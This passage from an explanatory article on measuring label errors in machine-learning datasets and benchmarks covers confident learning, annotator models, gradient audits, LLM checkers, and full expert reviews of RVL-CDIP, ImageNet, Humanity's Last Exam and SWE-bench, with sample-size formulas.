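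$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}} \cdot \frac{n_i}{n}.$$

The first row becomes 4/5 × 6/10 = 48% and 1/5 × 6/10 = 12%, and the second becomes 10% and 30%. The off-diagonal cells, where the two labels differ, add up to 12% + 10% = 22%, which is the estimated error rate. So confident learning returns a list of suspect pages (6 and 10) and an estimated number of wrong labels (2.2 in ten).

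### When confident learning provably works

Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds exactly the wrong labels under these conditions:

- Every record has one correct label.
- The chance of a given mistake depends only on the true class. A letter that looks like a memo is no more likely to get the label "memo" than any other letter.
- Each label is more common among the records that deserve it than among records of any other class. If 60% of letters have the label "letter", fewer than 60% of memos may have it.
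- The model's probabilities may be inaccurate, but each must fall on the same side of the threshold as the ideal probability, and no record may reach two thresholds.

The last condition leaves some room for error. In an example from MIT's lecture, the ideal probability is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.6, so the model's probability can be a third too low without changing the count.

The second condition is the least realistic, because real mistakes tend to be systematic. If annotators label most memo-like letters as memos, a model trained on three quarters of the pages will learn that mistake and predict the same wrong labels for the held-out quarter. The method will also work poorly on pages that fit no category. If most of them share one wrong label, as the placeholder pages in the tobacco documents do, the model can learn that label too.

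In their main experiment, Northcutt and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They changed labels at random, at a fixed rate for each pair of classes, which satisfies the second condition by design. Natural mistakes are harder to identify, and *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match well with those that people recognised. In 2021 Northcutt and two other researchers used the method to search ten well-known test sets for wrong labels, and another study tested it on the tobacco documents.

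The table of counts can also reveal badly designed categories. In ImageNet, confident learning estimated that 645 photographs of missiles had the label "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so the annotators weren't exactly wrong. Correcting the labels one by one would not remove the overlap between the two categories.

### Comparing several annotators

Confident learning assumes one label per record. Sometimes there are more: in an example from MIT's lecture, one annotator labels a picture "sports car" and two others label it "toy car". A model that the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 uses such disagreements to estimate each annotator's error rates, even though nobody knows the true labels. It usually works like this:

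1. Take the majority label of each record as a first guess at the truth.
2. Count how often each annotator gives each label to records of each supposed true class.
3. Use these rates to recalculate how probable each true label is for every record.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, let πₖ be the share of records in class k, and let θ⁽ᵃ⁾ₖₗ be the probability that annotator a gives the label l to a record of class k. If annotator a gave this record the label lₐ, then

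$$P(\text{true class } k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_a \theta^{(a)}_{k\,l_a}.$$

Suppose half of a set of photographs show boars and half show pigs. Ana is right 95% of the time, and Ben and Cleo are each right 60% of the time. Ana labels a photograph "boar" and the other two label it "pig". The weight for boar is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.076, and the weight for pig is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.009. The probability that the animal is a boar is 0.076/0.085, or 89%, although two of the three annotators chose "pig".

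Software can calculate the annotators' accuracies from how often they agree with one another. Ana would agree with Ben on 59% of the photographs and with Cleo on 59%, while Ben and Cleo would agree on only 52%. If both classes are equally common and equally hard, the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements between two annotators with accuracies a and b is (2a − 1)(2b − 1). This difference is 0.18 for Ana with either of the others and 0.04 for Ben with Cleo. So for Ana, (2a − 1)² = 0.18 × 0.18/0.04 = 0.81, which gives a = 0.95 if we assume she is better than chance.

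This calculation only works if the annotators make their mistakes independently. Suppose there are 50 boars and 50 pigs, and ten of the boars are pale, so Ana and Ben both mistake them for pigs. Cleo labels every animal correctly.

| Ana | Ben | Cleo | Truth | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boar | boar | boar | boar | 40 |
| pig | pig | boar | boar | 10 |
| pig | pig | pig | pig | 50 |

The Dawid and Skene model estimates that Ana and Ben never make mistakes and that Cleo mislabels 10 of 60 pigs. This explanation fits the table perfectly. The true explanation, that Ana and Ben mislabelled the same ten boars, fits badly. If each mislabelled 20% of the boars independently, they would both be wrong on only 4% of them, or two photographs. If the dataset stores the majority label, the estimated error rate is 0%, but the true rate is 10%. If Cleo had made the same mistakes, there would be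 no disagreement to analyse.

The model needs repeated labels, each linked to the annotator who gave it. It returns a probable label for every record and an error rate for each annotator. The probable labels can then be used to estimate the share of wrong labels in the dataset. Someone who inherits a dataset often can't use the model, because many datasets come with only the final labels.

### Watching a model train

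Other methods track each record's loss while a model trains. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the stored label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. A neural network tends to learn first what many records have in common and to memorise the exceptions later. Wrong labels are often exceptions, so their loss stays high for longer.

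A related measure is the margin, which is the model's score for the stored label minus its highest score for any other label. The area under the margin method averages the margin over the whole training run. Dataset cartography instead records the average probability the model gives the stored label during training and how much that probability varies.

All these methods need data saved during training. They mainly return a ranking, and according to MIT's lecture, a ranking by loss doesn't show where to stop. They can also flag unusual but correctly labelled records as errors, and they miss errors common enough for the model to learn as a rule.

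Counting the labels that differ from a network's predictions gives very different estimates at different points in training. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) show this in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, using a version of CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators. In the noisiest set, 39.4% of the labels they examined were wrong. After two passes through the training data, their network's predictions differed from 39.5% of the stored labels. After 40 passes, they differed from only 0.6%, because the network had memorised nearly all the mistakes.

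### The label-swap audit

A developer who takes over a finished model usually has no data from its training. Li and colleagues designed the label-swap audit for this situation. It uses the model's gradients to identify wrong labels. A gradient has one number for each parameter (a value that training adjusts). Each number measures how much a small change in that parameter would change the loss on a given record.

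The audit has five steps:

1. Compute the record's gradient with its stored label, ignore the signs, and divide every number by their total. The result, called the gradient allocation, is the share of the gradient that falls on each parameter.
2. Average the allocations of all records with the same stored label.
3. Compare the record's allocation with these averages and find the closest class other than its own.
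4. Compute the allocation again as if the record had the label of that other class.
5. Flag the record if it fits the other class better than its own.

To measure the fit, let q(y) be the allocation of a record under the label y, and μ_c the average allocation for class c. The cosine of two allocations is 1 if they have the same proportions. The fit is

$$m(y) = \cos(q(y), \mu_y) - \max_{c \ne y}\cos(q(y), \mu_c).$$

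Suppose a photograph of a cat has the label "dog". Its allocation has a cosine of 0.70 with the average for dogs and 0.74 with the average for cats, so m(dog) = −0.04. With the label "cat", the cosines might be 0.90 with the average for cats and 0.72 with the average for the next closest class, so m(cat) = 0.18. The audit flags the photograph and suggests "cat".

The gradient depends on both the picture and the label. The gradient for a cat labelled "dog" combines the picture-related part of a cat's gradient with the label-related part of a dog's, so it matches neither class well until the label changes. The gradient shrinks when the model memorises the wrong label. If p is the probability the model assigns to the stored label, every number in the gradient contains the factor 1 − p, which falls from 0.5 to 0.001 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.999. Dividing each number by the total cancels this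 factor.

Training can also change the remaining pattern, so the audit's accuracy depends on which parameters it examines. On the noisiest CIFAR-10 labels, the audit separated wrong labels from correct ones with an AUC of 0.965 when it used parameters from the last four blocks of the network, but 0.618 when it used only the final layer. Using the loss instead gave an AUC of 0.757 on the same model.

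### What the label-swap tests measured

Li and colleagues tested the audit in 22 noisy settings, pairing each of 11 sets of labels with two types of network. They removed the flagged records, trained the network again, and measured the change in its accuracy on correctly labelled test photographs. Accuracy rose in all 22 settings, by 11.5 percentage points on average. Removing the same number of records at random changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction.

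The average gain depends heavily on where the wrong labels came from. In ten settings, the researchers created the errors by giving 20%, 40% or 60% of the records a different label chosen at random. In another ten, the errors were real mistakes by human annotators. The last two used photographs of food from the web, each labelled with the search term that had found it.

| Source of the wrong labels | Settings | Share of labels wrong | Average gain in accuracy |
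|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 10 | 20–60% | 20.0 points |
| Human annotators | 10 | 5–40% | 5.1 points |
| Web searches | 2 | 18% | 1.7 points |

The random changes account for most of the 11.5 points because they include the highest error rates, where there is most to gain, and because random errors are easier to find. More than half of the gain for human labels comes from the noisiest CIFAR-10 set. A developer whose dataset has 10% natural errors can therefore expect a gain of a few points at most.

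The audit's estimate of the error rate also holds up better with random errors. These figures are for one of the two networks after it had memorised its training labels:

| Labels | Actually wrong | Model disagrees with label | Label-swap audit | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random changes | 20.3% | 0.2% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| CIFAR-10, human, fewest errors | 8.3% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 5.8% |
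| CIFAR-10, human, most errors | 39.4% | 0.6% | 28.9% | 34.3% |
| CIFAR-100, human | 41.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 34.7% |

On human labels, the audit's figure is best read as a minimum. At least 93% of the records the audit flagged in these four sets were wrong, but it missed many other errors, especially confusions between similar classes. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it found 28% of the errors within a group of related categories, such as one kind of tree labelled as another, and 54% of the rest. In a test with 1,000 species, it found 97% of the labels researchers had changed to a random species, but only 49% of those changed to a related one.

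Confident learning usually came closer to the true rate but had more false alarms. Its precision averaged 0.85 over the 11 sets of labels, compared with 0.94 for the audit. Its estimate can be close to the true rate even when many of the labels it flags are correct. For the food photographs, it estimated that 19.8% of the labels were wrong, and the true share was 19.2%, but its precision was only 0.46. It had found fewer than half of the wrong labels, and false alarms happened to make up the difference.

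Another test suggests that confident learning can misestimate the share of wrong labels when the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Li and colleagues changed 40% of the labels in each CIFAR-100 category to a single related category. These errors depend only on the true class, and 60% of each class keeps its correct label, so they meet the proof's conditions on label errors. Confident learning still estimated that 47.4% of the labels were wrong, when 39.9% were, and 56% of the labels it flagged were wrong. The model's probabilities must have been too inaccurate for the proof to apply.

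The label-swap audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 photographs on one graphics processor, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes to train its four extra models. The audit requires the finished model, access to its gradients, and the labelled training records. The owner can keep the data and send the auditor only 24 numbers per record when there are ten classes. That would be useful for hospital data, although the auditor has to trust the owner to calculate the numbers correctly.

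The audit worked much less well on text. Across nine settings with language models, its average AUC was 0.723. About 40% of the labels were wrong, but once the models had memorised them, the audit usually flagged 1% to 12% of the records. So a low figure for a text dataset is not evidence that the labels are good.

### Language models as checkers

A large language model can check labels without being trained on the dataset. A developer gives it each record and either asks for a label to compare with the stored one or asks whether the stored label is correct. The result is a list of suspicious records, sometimes with proposed corrections. To estimate the error rate from this list, someone still has to measure the model's precision and recall.

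In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four models to judge whether short texts agreed with their sources, in 640 records from four datasets. Where the models disagreed with the stored label, two of the researchers decided the case without seeing either answer. Between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. Fewer than half of the disagreements were label errors, but the share rose to over two thirds when the models were more than 95% confident. Nobody rechecked the labels that the models agreed with, so the error rates are minimums, and the share of wrong labels that the models caught is unknown.

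A better test has an expert judge the unflagged records as well. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), one author judged 500 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, and found errors in 190. A panel of language models had flagged 97.4% of these, and 64.5% of all the translations it flagged had errors. It mostly erred by reporting minor errors in translations that the author considered valid.

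That precision applies only to this sample, which was deliberately built to contain many errors. The panel wrongly flagged about 33% of the valid translations. If only 50 of 1,000 translations were faulty, the panel would catch about 49 of them but also flag some 310 of the 950 good ones, and its precision would fall to about 13%. A checker's precision on a bad dataset therefore doesn't carry over to a good one, even if it judges records equally well in both.

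False alarms are rarer in some tasks. The two reviewers in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* checked every record they audited and found that the model Gemma 4 had wrongly rejected only about 3% of the correct logical formulas in FOLIO. By contrast, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports that 65.4% of the flagged answers to cybersecurity questions were correct and 23.8% were wrong. A second model, GPT-5.4, made those judgements by consulting authoritative sources, so they do not show how the flags compare with expert judgement.

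The estimate also depends on the instructions given to the checker. *RealCompanion* (2026) describes an audit in which a model checked 1,533 conversation records, at first using instructions that described some of the data incorrectly. Correcting the instructions removed 305 serious flags that concerned only the written reasons for the reference answers. People then read a sample of these reasons and found errors in 34 of 40 flagged records and in none of 50 unflagged ones. By the Wilson formula, finding none in 50 is still compatible with an error rate of up to 7% among the unflagged records.

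Language models can be especially useful for finding labels that people left out. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) had to mark everything a sentence revealed about its speaker, for example that the person was vegetarian. An expert reviewed the records where a model and the annotators disagreed, and found that the annotators' labels were mostly right but that, for most attributes, they had missed many, often about half. The model had caught several of these omissions.

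### Using many models at once

Software can compare the answers of many models instead of asking a few for a verdict. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) does this with answers from 114 models to about 21,000 test questions. The method comes from the theory of school exams, where stronger students are more likely to give the official answer to a good question. If stronger models are less likely to give a question's official answer, that answer is probably wrong.

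For a model with ability θ, the probability of matching the stored answer is

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}},$$

where b is the difficulty of the question and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The probability starts near c for very weak models and approaches d for very strong ones. The program fits this curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. It flags the question if the second curve, on which the strongest models never give the stored answer, fits better.

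Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong answers. The program flagged 874 questions in total, and 81% had a wrong answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the others. At those rates, it found a little over half of the faulty questions. GLAD, a relative of the Dawid and Skene model that also estimates how difficult each record is, reached 81.5% on its top 200. The reference standard was again GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models, so mistakes those models share would count as correct.

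The main weakness of language models as checkers is that they can make the same mistakes, and adding more models doesn't necessarily help. Many are trained on the same public data, which may include the dataset under audit. One of the 114 models, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed with 78% of the wrong answers that the method had detected, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included these answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the tests.

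Models can also miss errors that a calculation would expose. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tested formal translations of mathematical statements by substituting numbers. In one dataset, this check flagged 41 translations labeled "correct", and experts confirmed a defect in every one. In another, they confirmed defects in 8 of 12 flagged translations. A language model that compared the meaning of the statements with their translations had missed many of these defects.

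## How accurate are these estimates when every record is then checked?

Finding out how many errors software misses requires checking the unflagged records too. Researchers did this for a sample of ImageNet in 2021, and Larson and Leach's team did it for all 400,000 tobacco documents. In both cases, confident learning had found at most about a quarter of the wrong labels.

### Ten test sets in 2021

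Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to search ten popular test sets for wrong labels. Five crowd workers reviewed each flagged record and chose the stored label, the software's suggested label, both, or neither. A record counted as an error if fewer than three workers chose the stored label alone. For QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews, which contain millions of records, the workers checked a random sample of the flagged records.

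| Test set | Contents | Flagged labels that were wrong | Error rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 categories | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | Small photographs, 100 categories | 26% | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | Photographs | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | Photographs | 54% | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Sketches | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Online discussions | 88% | 1.09% |
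| IMDB | Film reviews | 55% | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | Product reviews | 73% | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | Sound clips | 90% | 1.35% |
| Average | | 51% | 3.3% |

Precision ranged from 15% to 90%. The rates in the last column are lower bounds. Let f be the share of records that the software flags, a its precision, and b the share of unflagged records that are wrong. The error rate is

$$fa + (1-f)b.$$

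If nobody checks the unflagged records, the estimate treats b as zero. Even a small b can matter more than a, because most records are unflagged.

Northcutt and colleagues measured b for ImageNet. Experts examined one unflagged photograph from each of the 1,000 categories, and one flagged photograph from each of the 934 categories that had any. They spent 67 seconds on each photograph on average, compared with the crowd workers' 5 seconds. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged photographs and 16.0% of the others. The software had flagged 10.9% of the test set, so the estimated error rate is

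$$0.109 \times 0.414 + 0.891 \times 0.160 \approx 0.188.$$

That is about 19%, three times the 5.83% in the table. At these rates, the flagged photographs contained only 24% of the errors.

Much of the 19% consists of photographs that show two objects, so both labels fit. Without them, the rate is about 9%. The team that later relabelled all 50,000 photographs also accepted any correct label and found a rate of 12.1%.

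The study also found that removing the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole. But on the 1,428 photographs where the crowd workers preferred the software's label, the ranking almost reversed. The large model NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small model ResNet-18 went from last to first. Larger models had apparently learned more of ImageNet's mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if such photographs made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%.

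The reversal probably exaggerates the difference between models. A photograph could be among the 1,428 only if ResNet-50, the model used for confident learning, had favoured another label and people had agreed with it. This gives an advantage to ResNet-50, which ranked second on the corrected labels, and probably to the similar ResNet-18. A fairer comparison would need errors that people found without a model's help.

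### Checking all 400,000 tobacco documents

In a review described by Larson and Leach, seven undergraduate volunteers spent about two years reading every page in RVL-CDIP. They worked in batches of 1,000 pages with the same label and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to whether each page met the written definition of that category. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure", but only a sample of the "yes" answers, so the review is more likely to have missed errors than to have reported false ones.

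To see how consistent the annotators were, the team compared their judgments on 1,500 pages from five categories. The agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.74. Kappa corrects for the fact that people who call most labels correct will often agree by chance. With Pₒ for the share of judgments on which they agree and Pₑ for the share expected by chance,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

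A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If two annotators each judge 12% of the labels to be wrong, they would agree by chance on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of the pages. A kappa of 0.74 then means they agree on 94.5% and disagree on 5.5%. That is a lot of disagreement when only about a tenth of the labels are wrong, so the project lead's second look was important.

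The overall error rate was 10.5%, but it varied greatly between categories. The table shows six of the 16.

| Stored label | Page fits no category | Another label is correct | Several labels are correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 15.3% | 15.5% | 0.4% | 31.3% |
| Budget | 4.9% | 8.5% | 3.9% | 17.4% |
| Invoice | 5.8% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Form | 4.5% | 3.6% | 6.1% | 14.3% |
| Memo | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
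| Resume | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| All 16 categories | 5.2% | 3.8% | 1.5% | 10.5% |

Half of the errors are pages that fit no category. Many of the other errors go mainly in one direction. The reviewers moved 3,253 pages from "letter" to "memo", but only 92 from "memo" to "letter".

### Confident learning on the same pages

Larson and Leach then tested confident learning on the 40,000 test pages. They used predictions from 11 models trained on the separate training pages with their original labels. The reviewers had found 11.8% of the test labels wrong, counting the 1.0% they couldn't decide on. The table shows six of the models.

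| Model | Predictions that match the stored label | Estimated share of wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 2.0% | 57.1% | 10.5% |
| LayoutLM | 93.4% | 4.5% | 52.1% | 20.6% |
| DiT | 92.8% | 3.6% | 47.1% | 15.8% |
| BERT | 92.3% | 5.3% | 47.6% | 22.5% |
| VGG-16 | 91.3% | 6.0% | 42.6% | 22.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 88.7% | 3.4% | 44.9% | 16.4% |

Across all 11 models, the estimates ranged from 2.0% to 6.0% and were too low by a factor of two to six. Recall was between 10.5% and 22.8%.

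LayoutLMv3, the most accurate model by the stored labels, gave the lowest estimate. It disagreed with only 5.2% of those labels, sometimes because of its own mistakes, so confident learning had little to flag. On the 1,166 test pages that the reviewers had relabeled, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old label for 75.8% and the new one for 15.7%. A much simpler program that weighs only the words on the page predicted the old label for 56.8% and the new one for 34.6%.

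Those 1,166 pages suggest that a stronger model can learn more of a dataset's mistakes. They are better evidence of this than the ImageNet reversal, because no model was used to select them. But lower accuracy doesn't guarantee a better estimate. SqueezeNet was the least accurate of the 11 models, and its estimate was still only 3.4%.

More sensitive settings would help only a little. Flagging every page where a model's prediction differed from the stored label would find 23.5% to 38.4% of the errors, depending on the model. The models therefore repeated the stored label on more than 60% of the pages whose labels the reviewers hadn't accepted. Checking the 4,719 most suspicious pages, the same number as there were wrong labels, would find 34.5% to 40.0% of the errors.

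Confident learning assumes that every record has exactly one correct label, so it may be fairer to compare its estimates with only the 1,166 relabelled pages, which had a wrong label and a single correct alternative. Those pages make up 2.9% of the test set, and the estimates range from 2.0% to 6.0%. The totals are similar only because false alarms made up for the errors the software missed, as it found just 11% to 26% of those pages.

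The flags were also misleading about which categories had more errors. The software flagged 5.6% of the letters and 9.0% of the presentations, but in the test set 30.7% of the letters had wrong labels, compared with 6.3% of the presentations. An auditor who started with the category flagged more often would have checked the presentations first.

A random sample checked by people gave a much better estimate. In 2023 the same group had reviewed 1,000 training pages from each of the 16 categories.

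| Training pages | Sample of 16,000 | Full review |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Several correct labels | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Total | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The sample's estimate was still too low by more than its sampling error of about 0.4 points. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more of the borderline pages, and that some errors become visible only after someone has seen many pages. For example, press releases appear under both "news article" and "presentation". The annotators had to review many pages from both categories before they noticed that press releases were more common under "presentation". The reviewers may also have become stricter as they gained experience.

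### How the scores changed

RVL-CDIP has defects besides wrong labels. About 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can recognise them from memory. In addition, 92% of the documents carry an identification code stamped on them for the lawsuits. A program given only these codes classifies 69% of the pages correctly, because the codes show which company and batch a page came from.

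Larson and Leach retrained 13 models to measure the effect of these defects. The table shows four of those models, including two simple linear classifiers.

| Accuracy | Original data | Corrected test labels | Corrected training and test labels | Duplicates and codes also removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 94.8% | 94.6% | 97.5% | 96.5% |
| Linear classifier, words and image | 93.1% | 94.8% | 97.1% | 96.0% |
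| RoBERTa | 92.5% | 93.6% | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Linear classifier, words only | 88.9% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 90.3% |

With all the defects corrected, the 13 models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than on the original data. Correcting the labels raised the scores, but removing the duplicates and codes lowered them. Part of the gain comes from the corrected test being easier, because it leaves out 3,553 pages that fit no category, fit several, or left the reviewers undecided.

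The models' ranking also depends on which labels are corrected. LayoutLMv3 led the better linear classifier by 1.7 points on the original data. With corrected test labels, it fell slightly behind, because it had learned more of the errors in the training labels. When both models were trained on corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 led again, by 0.4 points. A developer who corrects only the test labels may therefore reject a model that would be best if trained on corrected labels.

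The wrong labels reduced accuracy more than these scores suggest. Larson and Leach also tested the models on 1,002 pages from outside the tobacco archive. Training on corrected labels raised LayoutLMv3's accuracy on those pages by 13.5 points, from 83.7% to 97.2%, compared with 2.7 points on the tobacco pages. Nearly all of the improvement came from 176 handwritten pages. Models trained on the original labels classified only 16% to 31% of these correctly, which rose to 93% with corrected labels.

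### Expert reviews of tests for language models

In tests for language models, the "label" is usually a reference answer, and checking it can require an expert in the subject. MMLU is a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes a manual review of 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. Where possible, the annotators found a question's original source before deciding that its answer was wrong. The study estimates that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but 57% of the sampled virology questions did.

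Error rates are higher in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions, partly because its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, kept questions that leading models had failed. A model usually "fails" a question whose reference answer is wrong. If 5 of 100 proposed questions had wrong reference answers and the models could solve 80% of the other 95, the makers would keep all 5 faulty questions but only 19 good ones, so 21% of the final test would be faulty.

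Later expert review could have removed such questions, but the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, used such a system and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions. It concluded that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers.

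The test's makers then reviewed questions in biology, chemistry and health themselves. A revised version of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reports that experts disagreed with 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Much of the gap between 29% and 18% may therefore come from how many experts have to object.

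*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a similar problem in physics, where 16 of 99 questions had a reference answer that was incorrect or physically impossible. The 95% Wilson interval for the error rate is 10% to 25%. This range applies only to similar questions, because the researchers chose text-only questions that require several steps of reasoning.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several AI models tried to solve the question eight times. The team's own experts then made the final decision. Where a question seemed fixable, two independent groups of experts proposed corrections.

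| Result of the review | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged | 668 | 27% |
| Revised | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores, so these figures don't mean that 46% of the answers were wrong. We can use the published results to estimate the share of text-only records with a revised question or answer. GPT-5.2's score rose by 38.04 points on those records and by 9.95 points on all text-only records. If the whole gain came from those records, they make up 9.95/38.04 = 26% of the total. The figures for most of the other models also give about 26%.

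The corrections raised the models' scores by roughly 8 to 11 points but didn't change their ranking. Some of that gain may come from the review method, because reviewers are likely to look more closely at an answer that several strong models reject and can miss a wrong answer that the models all share. The reviewers work at Alibaba, which also develops some of the models they tested, although models from other companies gained about as much.

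The makers now maintain HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting with help from outside experts. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, they have also replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Comparing scores on the two versions therefore can't isolate the effect of the corrections.

Programming benchmarks often use automatic tests as the reference standard. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. For each one, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the program, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those without serious flaws.

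That review missed many flaws, as OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the hidden tests required a function called "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

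OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole collection. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of all 500, and the true rate is at least that high because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Some models also passed tests that should have been almost impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed this way, and on one of them its reasoning mentioned a detail from the software's later release notes. It had evidently learned about the official solution in training, much as LayoutLMv3 had learned the wrong labels of the tobacco documents.

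OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that software flagged 286 of the 731 tasks and five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1% of the whole test. AI agents working with a researcher found 200 (27.4%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The detailed review covered only flagged tasks, so it doesn't show how many of the other 445 are broken.

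These tests can lower scores by being too strict and rejecting good solutions, or raise them by checking too little and accepting bad ones. The engineers found that checking too little was the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, more than twice the agents' 4.1%.

### Errors or different definitions?

Because the reviewers of the tobacco documents wrote the category definitions themselves, Larson and Leach describe the 10.5% as the error rate under their own published criteria. They consider the boundary between letters and memos the most debatable.

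The error rate depends on how the categories are defined. The reviewers moved 3,345 pages between "letter" and "memo", and by coincidence the same number between "budget" and "invoice". If we accept the original labels for these pages, which make up 1.7% of the dataset, the error rate falls from 10.5% to 8.8%. If we accept the original label for every page that fits at least one category, it falls to 5.2%. Broader definitions could lower that figure further, but some labels are wrong under any reasonable definition, such as "advertisement" for a page that says "image not available".

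The definitions also favour the original labels in one respect, because the reviewers based them on what each category already contained. Where a type of document was labelled consistently, the reviewers kept that label. For example, a handwritten letter still counts as "handwritten".

Larson and Leach's results also allow an independent check. They asked five AI models to classify the page images using only the names of the categories. These models hadn't trained on the tobacco labels or seen the reviewers' definitions. One of them, SigLIP 2, was right on 58.8% of the 35,280 test pages whose labels the reviewers had accepted. When the 1,166 relabelled pages were added, it was right on 58.7% of 36,446 pages. It must therefore have given the new label to about

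$$0.587 \times 36{,}446 - 0.588 \times 35{,}280 \approx 650$$

of the relabelled pages, or 56%. It agreed with the reviewers' corrections almost as often as with labels that nobody disputed. The same calculation gives 57% for ALIGN, 58% for SigLIP, 63% for Jev and 41% for CLIP, each accurate to about 3 points because of rounding. Four of the five models therefore preferred the new label to the old one, which suggests that most of the corrections fit the ordinary meaning of the category names. The calculation doesn't help with pages that fit no category, because the models had to choose one of the 16.

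Definitions can also be in dispute when a question seems to have an exact answer. One question in Humanity's Last Exam is about a method for generating text faster, in which one language model drafts words and a second accepts or rejects them. It asks what share of the words the second model should accept if the two models are identical. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because small differences in how hardware does the calculations can make identical models disagree. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct for the algorithm in theory, but an engineer who measured the rate on a real computer might still get the original answer.

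## How many records must be checked, and which ones?

Few auditors can spend two years reading every record, as Larson and Leach's volunteers did, so most check a sample. The number of records they need depends on how precise the estimate has to be, and hardly at all on the size of the dataset.

### The size of a random sample

If an auditor draws n records at random and a share p of them are wrong, the 95% confidence interval extends about d on either side of p, where

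$$d = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

The normal approximation is simpler than the Wilson interval and close to it in large samples. At an error rate of 10%, estimating the rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004 = 864 records. Estimating it to within half a point takes about 13,800, because four times the precision requires sixteen times as many checks.

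The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, N, which matters only when the sample is a large part of the dataset. In that case, the auditor can divide the sample size, n, by 1 + (n − 1)/N.

| Records in the dataset | Checks for ±2 points | Checks for ±0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 795 | 5,800 |
| 40,000 | 846 | 10,300 |
| 400,000 | 862 | 13,400 |
| 10 million | 864 | 13,800 |

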